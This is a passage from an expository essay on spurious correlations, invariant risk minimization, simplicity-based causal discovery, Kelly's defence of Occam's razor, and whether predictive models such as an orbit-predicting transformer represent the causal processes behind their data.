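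"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a numerical example in which a model predicts Y from its cause X₁ and its effect X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus noise. X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The noise in X₂ has a variance of 1 in both.

| Variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y | Best weight on X₁, using both | Best weight on X₂, using both | Best weight on X₁ alone |
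|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

Ordinary training on the pooled data puts most of the weight on X₂, because X₂, an effect of Y, predicts Y more accurately than its cause X₁ does. If someone set X₂ to a million, the model's prediction would be absurd. Only the rule that uses X₁ alone has the same weights in both environments, and it stays correct after such a change.

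IRM aims to learn a representation of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. The practical version adds to the training loss a penalty that measures how quickly each environment's loss would fall if one scaled the network's output slightly up or down. If a cue is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, the best predictions from it are more confident in the second. No single scale suits both environments, so the penalty discourages the network from using the cue.

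Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which Marty and colleagues later used as the basis for their own dataset. The label depends on whether the digit is 5 or higher, but 25% of the labels are flipped. Color matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. In the training data, the color shortcut is both simpler and more accurate than the digit, so pooling more of that data would only strengthen the evidence for using it.

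| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

IRM came close to the result for networks trained on images without color, even though color was not specified as the problem. It also lost accuracy in the training environments, which is unavoidable when the shortcut helps predict the labels there.

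The theoretical guarantee covers only linear models, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar one for nonlinear models. It also requires more environments as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and a representation that keeps five independent combinations of them, it requires at least seven environments, though two were often enough in their experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that even the proof for the practical version covers only a special family of linear environments.

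IRM has done less well on other data. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that it did no better than ordinary training on a different set of colored digits, with either of two ways of dividing the data into environments. Converting the images to grayscale worked perfectly. Environment records also can't expose a cue that is equally reliable in every environment. If every hospital in the training data marked its X-rays the same way, knowing which hospital an image came from would not help.

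### Sets of models trained to differ

Another approach is to train many models on the same data and make them rely on different patterns. In 2021, Teney and colleagues trained models to fit the same labels and penalized pairs whose outputs responded similarly to small changes in the same input. Each training image combined four tiles, one each from MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, and each tile predicted which of two classes the image belonged to. The researchers then tested each model on images in which only one tile was informative. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each set, where chance is 50%.

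| Models | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models trained to differ | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models trained to differ | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary models trained with only that tile informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used the digit, although each started from different random weights. The models trained to differ from one another together used all four tiles.

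Gains on more realistic images were small. One test used photographs of activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice when the training photographs showed climbing on rock. The accuracy of the best of 64 models rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but it also reached 67.0% with a penalty that only limited how strongly each model responded to changes in its input. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best model's average accuracy on a style absent from training rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best model by its accuracy on the test images.

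Training models to differ produces candidates, but finding one that relies on the causal pattern requires information that the training data lacked. Teney and colleagues suggest using a few examples from new conditions, or asking an expert to check which part of the image each model uses. Their later work with learned activation functions also required extra information. They used validation images in which only one tile was informative to find activation functions that steered a network toward either a digit or a photograph. However, they report that with enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the simple tile.

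Lee and colleagues add unlabeled images from the new conditions and labels for a few of them. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Each head has to fit the training labels, while a penalty pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabeled images toward statistical independence. The penalty rewards independence rather than disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the new images could still be using the same feature. The researchers then obtain labels for the images on which the heads disagree most, usually 16, and keep the most accurate head. In the cow and camel example, a single labeled photograph of a cow in a desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

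Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds in which every water bird in the training data appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method did worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. Using the extra labels to choose between two ordinary models gave only 36.0%, because both models had learned the background. Their implementation of the 2021 method by Teney and colleagues reached 33.4%, but it used only two models, far fewer than Teney and colleagues had used.

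DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, a collection of tumor images. Its accuracy was 90.4% on images from a hospital absent from the labeled training data, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods. DivDis was weaker on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. An earlier method, JTT, reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned its settings using labels that identified the groups, but only 40.6% without those labels.

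The unlabeled images must include some in which the cue appears without the causal feature, or the causal feature without the cue. If every available photograph of a water bird shows water in the background, a head that detects water and a head that detects the bird will make the same prediction on all of them, and labeling more of those photographs cannot show which head to keep.

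## Simplicity as a guide to cause and effect

IRM and DivDis rely on information from changed conditions, such as a second hospital or a photograph of a cow in a desert. In causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data, researchers often have only observations from one set of conditions. Many of their methods make up for this with a preference for simple causal explanations.

### Causal graphs and interventions

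Across countries, the number of breeding storks correlates with the number of human births. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, suggest land area as an obvious explanation, since larger countries tend to have more of both. They define causation by intervention. X causes Y if setting X to different values, while leaving the rest of the system alone, changes the distribution of Y:

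P(Y | do(x)) ≠ P(Y | do(x′)) for some x and x′

Here do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x, instead of just observing that value. A country with few storks probably has few births, but removing a country's storks would not lower its birth rate.

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and its descendants are the variables reachable from it by following arrows. Researchers usually assume that the arrows form no loops and that the graph includes every common cause of its variables. The causal Markov condition links the graph to the data by requiring that each variable, given the values of its parents, be statistically independent of all other variables except its descendants. For example, if a switch controls a current and the current lights a lamp, someone who knows the current learns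 nothing more about the lamp from the switch.

Different graphs can imply the same independences. The switch and the lamp would also be independent given the current if the arrows ran from lamp to current to switch, or from the current to both. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and independences alone are not enough to tell them apart. A graph in which two arrows meet at one variable implies different independences. An empty battery and a broken starter motor are normally unrelated, but each can stop a car from starting. Mooij and colleagues point out that the two become related for a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start, because finding a good battery makes a broken starter much more likely.

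The Markov condition does not rule out unnecessary arrows. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it is compatible with any data. Many methods therefore also assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain only the independences the graph implies. If the switch and the lamp are independent given the current, faithfulness rules out a direct arrow between them.

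### The graph with the fewest arrows

Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, replace faithfulness with a direct preference for few arrows. Their method works as follows:

1. Put the variables in some order.
2. Draw an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one if the two are dependent given all the other variables that precede the later one.
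3. Do this for every possible order and keep the graph with the fewest arrows.

Every graph built this way satisfies the Markov condition, so the method chooses between them only by their number of arrows. When the data are normally distributed and their covariances are known exactly, the method is equivalent to maximizing fit with a fixed penalty for each arrow. This penalty acts like a prior that favors graphs with fewer arrows.

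Raskutti and Uhler prove that, without sampling error, the method finds the true graph, up to Markov equivalence, if and only if every non-equivalent graph that satisfies the Markov condition has more arrows. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. In one of their examples, the true arrows are 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 1→4, and two influences cancel so that variables 1 and 2 are independent given variable 4. A method that deletes an arrow whenever it finds such an independence would lose 1→2. The fewest-arrows rule keeps it, because every non-equivalent graph that fits has at least five arrows.

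In simulations with up to eight variables, the rule recovered the true connections more often than the leading alternatives. The main obstacle is computation, because the number of possible orders grows from 40,320 for eight variables to about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20.

### A simple graph that gives the wrong answer

The rule fails when the true graph is not the sparsest one that fits. Suppose a heater uses an outdoor sensor to offset the weather. Let X be how cold it is outside, Y the heater's output and Z the indoor temperature, each measured from its average in suitable units:

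Y = X + e₁

Z = Y − X + e₂

The disturbances e₁ and e₂ are random and independent of each other and of X. Cold weather turns up the heater, which warms the house, but the cold also cools the house directly, so the true graph has the arrows X→Y, Y→Z and X→Z. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = e₁ + e₂. The two effects of the weather cancel exactly, so the indoor temperature is independent of the cold outside.

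The graph X→Y←Z has only two arrows and implies only one independence, between X and Z. It therefore fits the data perfectly, and the fewest-arrows rule selects it. If X, e₁ and e₂ are all normal with variance 1, the simpler graph reproduces the observations with Y = X + Z/2 plus independent noise. Both graphs predict that the indoor temperature will average 5 when the heater's output happens to be 10, but their predictions for interventions differ.

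| Intervention | Average result, true graph | Average result, two-arrow graph |
|---|---|---|
| Set X (cold outside) to 10 | Y = 10, Z = 0 | Y = 10, Z = 0 |
| Set Y (heater output) to 10 | Z = 10 | Z = 0 |
| Set Z (indoor temperature) to 10 | Y = 0 | Y = 5 |

In the simpler graph, turning up the heater has no effect on the indoor temperature. More observations would not correct this, because each possible dataset has the same probability under both graphs, so the simpler graph always keeps the advantage of its higher prior probability.

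### How often effects cancel

The usual defense of faithfulness is that exact cancellations almost never happen. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, analyze a general version of this example, with Y = aX + e₁ and Z = bY + cX + e₂. If X has a variance of 1, the covariance of X and Z is

c + ab

which is zero for the heater because a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1. The combinations of a, b and c that make it zero form a surface inside a cube of possible values, and a surface has no volume. A random point in the cube therefore has zero probability of landing on it.

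Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) state in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* that this argument assumes each mechanism arises independently of the others. The heater violates that assumption because whoever calibrated it chose *a* to offset the effect of the weather. Exact or nearly exact cancellation is plausible in any system that regulates a quantity, whether the system was engineered, like the heater, or evolved, like the body's control of its temperature.

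Near-cancellations are a problem even without a regulator. If a, b and c are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the covariance c + ab falls within 0.05 of zero about 5% of the time. In larger graphs, there are many more places where a real dependence could be very weak. With ten variables, there are 11,520 ways to choose a pair and a set of other variables to hold fixed.

Uhler and colleagues generated random graphs with ten variables, an average of two neighbors per variable and uniformly distributed coefficients. They checked whether each graph had at least one real dependence with a correlation below a given threshold. The last column of the table gives the number of examples at which chance alone typically produces correlations as large as the threshold.

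| Correlation threshold | Share of graphs with a real dependence below it | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly all | 100 |
| 0.01 | About 90% | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | About 70% | 1,000,000 |

Some of these weak dependences come from weak arrows rather than cancellation. To separate the two causes, the researchers repeated the simulations without small coefficients. This removed much of the problem in trees, where only one path connects any two variables and nothing can cancel. It made almost no difference in graphs with many paths between the same variables, because strong effects can also nearly cancel.

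The shares overstate the danger for any method that doesn't rely on all of these dependences. But they fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted just the dependences between directly connected variables, which a common method called the PC algorithm relies on. The results also depend on the coefficients being uniformly distributed, which may not be true of real systems.

If the heater's calibration were slightly off, the cancellation would be incomplete and X and Z would be weakly dependent. Enough data would then rule out the two-arrow graph, but it would not identify the true graph, because each of the six possible orders of the three variables gives a three-arrow graph that fits. The heater affects the indoor temperature in only half of these graphs.

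### Separate descriptions of cause and mechanism

With only two variables, counting arrows cannot determine the direction of causation, because X→Y and Y→X each have one arrow and neither implies any independence between the variables. Janzing and Schölkopf propose comparing description lengths instead. They assume that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect are separate parts of nature, so describing one should not help to shorten the description of the other. For instance, *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) notes that more efficient solar cells change how sunlight becomes power but do not change the sunlight.

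Let C be the cause and E the effect. On this assumption, the shortest description of their joint distribution consists of the shortest description of P(C) followed by the shortest description of P(E | C). Since P(E) and P(C | E) also determine the joint distribution, their descriptions cannot be shorter in total. Up to a constant,

K(P(C)) + K(P(E | C)) = K(P(C, E)) ≤ K(P(E)) + K(P(C | E))

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. The rule is to infer the direction with the smaller total.

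Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate this with a variable X that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and shifts the average of Y. Given X, Y is normally distributed with mean μ + λX and standard deviation σ. Suppose each number takes 20 bits to describe. In the direction X→Y, the distribution of X takes almost no bits, and the mechanism takes 60 bits, 20 each for μ, λ and σ. In the direction Y→X, the distribution of Y has two humps and already takes 60 bits, because it depends on the same three numbers. The probability that X is 1 follows an S-shaped curve in Y, with its midpoint at μ and a steepness that depends on λ/σ². Describing the midpoint and steepness separately takes another 40 bits, so the total is 100.

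The extra 40 bits repeat information already in the distribution of Y. The curve has to be centered between the two humps and have exactly the right steepness. If someone chose its midpoint and steepness independently of the distribution of Y, Y given X would no longer be normally distributed. Janzing and Schölkopf take such a match as a sign that Y→X is the wrong direction. They also prove that the total for the wrong direction is at most about twice the total for the right one, because the joint distribution determines both parts of the wrong direction's total.

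The result depends on describing the two parts separately. If the second description could reuse the first, both directions would have the same total length up to a constant, by a theorem called the symmetry of information. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that this is why Janzing and Schölkopf needed an additional postulate. A preference for short descriptions therefore cannot determine the causal direction without assuming that causes and mechanisms are unrelated.

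The heater violates that assumption too. The coefficient for its response to cold has to match the coefficients that determine the indoor temperature, so the mechanisms share information. Janzing and Schölkopf note that their postulate implies faithfulness, a result they credit to Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx. They would read the shared information as evidence of a further causal link, such as an engineer who designed both mechanisms. That is reasonable here, but it means the postulate rules out the true three-arrow graph if the graph omits the engineer.

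Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so applying the rule requires a computable substitute. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* uses description length in a computable code, and *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) uses Bayesian model comparison to compare the two causal directions. The choice of code or prior can affect the inferred direction.

### Testing the direction with additive noise

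Another approach restricts the kind of mechanism in a way that data can test. Additive-noise methods assume that the effect is some function of the cause, plus noise that is independent of the cause:

Y = f(X) + E

Suppose X is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a coin toss adds 0 or 1 to give Y. Y varies by the same amount whatever the value of X, but how much X varies depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, but if Y is 2, X can be 1 or 2. X therefore can't be a function of Y plus independent noise, so only X→Y satisfies the assumption.

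Hoyer and colleagues proved in 2009 that, apart from special cases, only one direction satisfies the assumption that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise independent of the cause. The best-known exception is a linear relationship in which the cause and the noise are both normally distributed. For example, if Y = X + E, and X and E each have a variance of 1, then X equals Y/2 plus normal noise independent of Y, so both directions fit equally well.

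To apply the method, researchers fit a curve that predicts Y from X and measure how strongly the leftover errors depend on X. They do the same with X and Y swapped, and choose the direction in which the errors depend less on the input. Mooij and colleagues regard this as a special case of Occam's razor. If Y caused X but the data fit an additive-noise model from X to Y, the distribution of Y and the mechanism that produces X from Y would have to match in an unlikely way.

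The same idea can rule out the heater's misleading graph if the disturbances are not normally distributed. Suppose that e₁ and e₂ are each −1 or 1, decided by a coin toss. Under the two-arrow graph, the best prediction of Y is still X + Z/2, which leaves an error of (e₁ − e₂)/2. When Z is 2 or −2, the two disturbances are equal and the error is 0. When Z is 0, the error is −1 or 1. Since the error depends on Z, the two-arrow graph is not an additive-noise model, while the true graph is. A method that uses the shape of the noise distribution can therefore reject a graph even if it has fewer arrows and satisfies the Markov condition.

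Mooij and colleagues tested such methods on 95 real pairs of variables whose causal direction they considered known, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. They weighted the pairs so that each source dataset counted equally. One of the best methods, the original by Hoyer and colleagues, got 63% (±10 percentage points) of the directions right, compared with 50% for guessing. When it also ranked its answers by confidence, it scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mooij and colleagues conclude that some methods can tell cause from effect, but say they need more pairs for statistically significant conclusions.

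The version that scored each direction by message length, a form of description length, did hardly better than chance on the real pairs, though it did well in some simulations. Versions that assumed normal distributions also did poorly, probably because real data are rarely normally distributed. Small technical choices also mattered. One version did worse than chance because it ignored repeated values, which are common in rounded measurements.

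The test was also easier than most practical problems because one variable in each pair was known to cause the other. In epidemiology and economics, researchers often know which variable could cause the other and want to find out whether a third factor produces the correlation. Mooij and colleagues do not claim that their methods can answer that question.

### Kelly's defense of Occam's razor

All these methods require the true causal structure to be simple, or at least uncoordinated, in some particular way. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, whose view of the razor as a guide to inquiry Shalizi favors, tries to avoid such an assumption. His *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005) compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a thermometer stuck on one reading. Kelly accepts that simpler models can predict better by avoiding overfitting, but argues that a model can match the distribution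 of the data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about causes.

Kelly also rejects Bayesian defenses of Occam's razor as circular. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in ten, and the evidence rules out nine of the ten versions of the complex theory. If each theory starts with a probability of 50%, each version of the complex theory starts at 5%, so the simple theory ends up ten times as probable as the remaining version. If all eleven possibilities start out equally probable, the remaining two end up equally probable. On Kelly's view, the simple theory wins only because of how someone chose to divide the prior.

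His own defense of Occam's razor concerns how often an investigator has to change their mind. For example, a machine might emit particles at irregular intervals and stop at an unknown time, and the investigator has to say how many it will emit in total. An investigator who follows Occam's razor always answers with the number seen so far, so each new particle forces at most one change of answer.

Suppose another investigator has seen two particles and guesses three. If no more appear, they must eventually switch to two, or they will never reach the right answer if it is two. A third particle may then appear and force them back to three. They have changed their answer twice, while someone following the razor would have changed it once, from two to three.

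Kelly suggests that arrows in a causal graph are like these particles, because an effect may be so weak that it takes a very large sample to detect. For example, if the heater's calibration is slightly off, an investigator who starts with the two-arrow graph will have to add an arrow once there are enough data. An investigator who starts with more arrows than are needed to fit the data may have to remove one and later put it back. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) proves a more general result that also takes into account how many false answers the investigator gives and when reversals occur. An investigator minimizes all of these in the worst case if and only if they always choose the simplest theory that fits and keep it for as long as it remains the simplest.

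Kelly's argument applies only to the worst case. An investigator who guesses three at the start may be lucky and never have to change their answer. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, notes that Kelly does not claim that the razor leads to fewer reversals on average. The argument also does not show that the simplest theory is more likely to be true at any given moment.

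Kelly's definition of simplicity is more controversial. He calls a theory more complex if an efficient investigator might have to go through more other answers before reaching it. This ranking depends on the structure of the question, so it doesn't vary with the choice of programming language, as description length does. But the definition partly builds in the link between simplicity and few reversals, and the ranking may not match what scientists ordinarily call simple. Shalizi writes in *Occam's Razor* that he expects such problems with the definitions can be solved.

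A commenter on the forum post *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem* argues that if there are a great many kinds of fundamental particle, some law probably explains their number, so an investigator who looked for a short program might find the truth sooner than one who counted the particles one by one. Another commenter replies that this assumes the universe has low Kolmogorov complexity, the kind of assumption Kelly's argument avoids. The example still shows that which method is "faster" depends on whether one measures time or reversals of opinion, since the investigator who guesses a law may reach the truth earlier but risks more reversals.

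The theorem also applies only to investigators whose methods are certain to reach the truth eventually, and Fitzpatrick doubts that scientists often have such methods. If the heater is exactly calibrated, no amount of observation would reveal the missing arrow, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the two-arrow graph. Fitzpatrick adds that the argument did not yet cover theories that make only probabilistic claims about the data, which include most causal graphs. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, extend the argument to methods whose answers involve chance.

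Fitzpatrick's main objection is that people use theories to make decisions before inquiry is finished. Passengers board an aircraft because they trust the predictions of aerodynamics for that flight, and their trust can't be justified by a promise of fewer reversals in the long run. Someone deciding whether to turn up the heater on a cold night is in the same position. Kelly's argument may justify starting with the two-arrow graph, but it gives no reason to expect that graph to be right about what the heater will do.

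## Whether a good predictor represents the process behind the data

The heater's two-arrow graph predicts new observations exactly as well as the true graph, but it is wrong about what the heater does. Predictive accuracy therefore differs from representativeness, which is how closely a model's parts and dependencies match those of the causal process. A representative model stays correct when someone intervenes. When data are limited, a model that leaves out a real cause can even predict better than one that includes it.

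### When the true model predicts worse

Suppose an outcome depends strongly on one cause and weakly on another:

y = x₁ + 0.1x₂ + noise

The two causes and the noise are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher has to estimate the coefficients from n examples and can use both causes or x₁ alone.

Leaving out x₂ adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the average squared error on new examples, however large n is. Including x₂ adds about 1/n, from the chance error in estimating its coefficient. Both models also add about 1/n from estimating the coefficient of x₁. The table shows the error that each model adds to the unavoidable noise.

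| Examples | Both causes | x₁ only | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.050 | x₁ only |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.030 | x₁ only |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | Tie |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | Both causes |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | Both causes |

With fewer than about 100 examples, the false, simpler model predicts better. This threshold rises as the cause gets weaker. If the coefficient were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the simpler model would predict better until about 10,000 examples.

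The simpler model is wrong about interventions on x₂. Raising x₂ by 10 would raise y by 1, but the simpler model predicts no change. The true model includes the right causes, but with little data it may predict no better. With 50 examples, its estimate of the coefficient is typically off by 0.14, so its prediction for the same intervention is typically off by 1.4 and has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time. More data will correct these errors, while the simpler model will always predict that x₂ has no effect.

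Correlated causes make the conflict worse. Suppose a third factor influences both x₁ and x₂, so that their correlation is 0.9. The simpler model can then use x₁ as a stand-in for x₂, so leaving x₂ out adds only 0.0019 to the error instead of 0.01. This keeps the simpler model ahead until there are about 530 examples. But its coefficient for x₁ settles at 1.09 instead of 1, so it also gives the wrong effect for a change in x₁.

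Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers often confuse explanation with prediction. In many disciplines, they use statistical models almost entirely for causal explanation and assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. Yarkoni (2017) similarly argues that in psychology, a biased and psychologically implausible model can often predict behavior better than one closer to the process that generated the data.

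Complexity alone is a poor guide to whether a model matches the process behind the data. Here the more complex model has the right causes, but the lookup table of serial numbers in the earlier image example was far more complex than the causal feature and unrelated to it.

### A network that predicts orbits

For a neural network, it is harder to say which process the model represents, because its weights don't correspond to named causes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this with planetary orbits, where the true process is known. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems:

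F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Newton's law of gravitation is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns anything like this law.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The network received the planets' positions as a sequence of tokens and learned to predict the next token. One step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that assumed the planet had not moved. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1/1,000 of the baseline's.

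Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by looking at how it generalized from a little new information. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state, which determines what happens next. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of the state. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset, training it a little further. If the network organized orbits by their state, the copies should give similar outputs for similar states. Instead, they often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

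In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict forces directly. They trained it on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarize its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's law. Three did not include distance, such as cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple method that had access to the true state.

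A smaller test used three language models available in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the orbits of five simulated planets and the strength of the force at ten of the 450 points in each orbit, but the prompt didn't identify these numbers as forces. Most of their predictions for the other points were poor, although their training data presumably covered Newton's law many times.

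Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always proposed legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Different boards can allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as alike. A network that has to predict only the next move doesn't need to keep every distinction between boards.

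But the networks did learn something useful about the board. A transformer first trained on moves could learn to predict which player had more tiles with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The results therefore support the claim that the networks represent the process only partly.

### Objections to the orbit experiment

The main orbit data contain almost no information about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, and the simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so even an ideal learner could not work out the mass from such an orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and giving the network two correct answers from each new system. The results were still poor, and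 the formula they recovered, m₁ / e^r, was still wrong.

Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no law. The strange formulas, a different one for each sample, suggest that the predictions were bad, but they don't show that the network used five different laws.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The network started training with no information about which bins were neighbors, so it had to learn the layout of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this layout only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

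They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates instead, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. They then tested how well a linear formula could recover certain quantities from the network's internal signals, where a score of 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Reading the force | Reading the shape of the ellipse |
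|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with a short history resembled Newton's approach, and those with a long history resembled Kepler's. The long-history networks predicted more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than computing a force from two points. Accuracy and representativeness conflict here, as in the regression example, but this time both approaches are simple, since an ellipse and the law of gravitation each take only a few numbers to describe.

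The difference would matter if something pushed a planet off course. Its earlier positions would lie on an ellipse it no longer follows, but a rule based on its last two positions would soon predict correctly again. Liu and colleagues also speculate that the Newtonian networks would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

Their setup made Newton's approach much easier to find. With short time steps, a planet's next position is approximately

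2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To predict the next position from only the last two, a network has to compute the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. The central body also had the same mass in every orbit, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. In the original experiment, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten, so two positions would not have been enough. The researchers therefore showed that a transformer can learn the force when its design leaves little alternative. They acknowledge that they had to know which quantity to look for. Being able to read a quantity from a network also does not prove that the network uses it.

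### Agents that adapt to interventions

The orbit network failed when its task changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study what a system must have learned if it keeps succeeding when its environment changes. They prove that if an agent can make the best possible decision after every intervention in a large set, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and its associated probabilities.

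A lamp with an unreliable switch shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose the lamp is lit 80% of the time when the switch is up and 30% of the time when it is down. An agent guesses whether the lamp is lit and earns a point if it is right. It knows which interventions are possible and how likely each one is, but it can't see the lamp. An observer who knows neither 80% nor 30% can work out both from the agent's guesses:

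1. Tell the agent that someone will put the switch up with probability q and otherwise force the lamp off. The lamp is then lit with probability 0.8q. As q rises, the agent changes its guess from "off" to "lit" at q = 0.625. At that point the probability must be one half, so the observer calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.
2. Tell the agent that someone will put the switch down with probability q and otherwise force the lamp on. The lamp is now lit with probability 1 − 0.7q, and the agent changes its guess at about q = 0.714. The observer calculates 1 − 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.3.

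The two probabilities differ, so the switch affects the lamp. An agent that had learned only how often the lamp is lit overall could not have changed its guesses at the right points. The proof extends this method step by step to every variable that influences the agent's payoff, including variables the agent never observes.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis but gives no treatment.
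- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does well after interventions on every variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of them.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average.

If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may omit weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

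The forum post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* raises two objections. One is that the agent in the theorem is told which intervention has occurred, while real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this point. Adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires everything the easier one does.

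The more serious objection is that the theorem concerns only the agent's behavior. It shows that an observer could build a causal model by querying the agent, but not that the agent contains or uses such a model. The post compares this to a classic theorem in economics, which derives a utility function from a person's bets without implying that the person calculates with one. Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which is compatible with this reading.

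Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves tools around a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace interventions on the environment with a wide range of goals. Their agents can observe everything in a finite environment whose rules stay fixed, and must be able to carry out sequences of up to n subgoals. If such an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, an observer can recover the probability P that an action leads to a given result with an error of at most

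√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a result happens half the time and an agent is at most 10% worse than the best, the error is at most 0.11 for sequences of 50 subgoals and 0.011 for 5,000. But Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect decisions reveal nothing useful about these probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best.

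These theorems are consistent with the orbit experiment, because they apply to systems that already succeed under many changes and don't show that training on observations produces such systems. Richens and Everitt state that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data leave the causal structure undetermined. The theorems also don't involve simplicity. For the agent to adapt, its causal model has to be correct, whether it is simple or complicated.

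### Correspondence instead of simplicity

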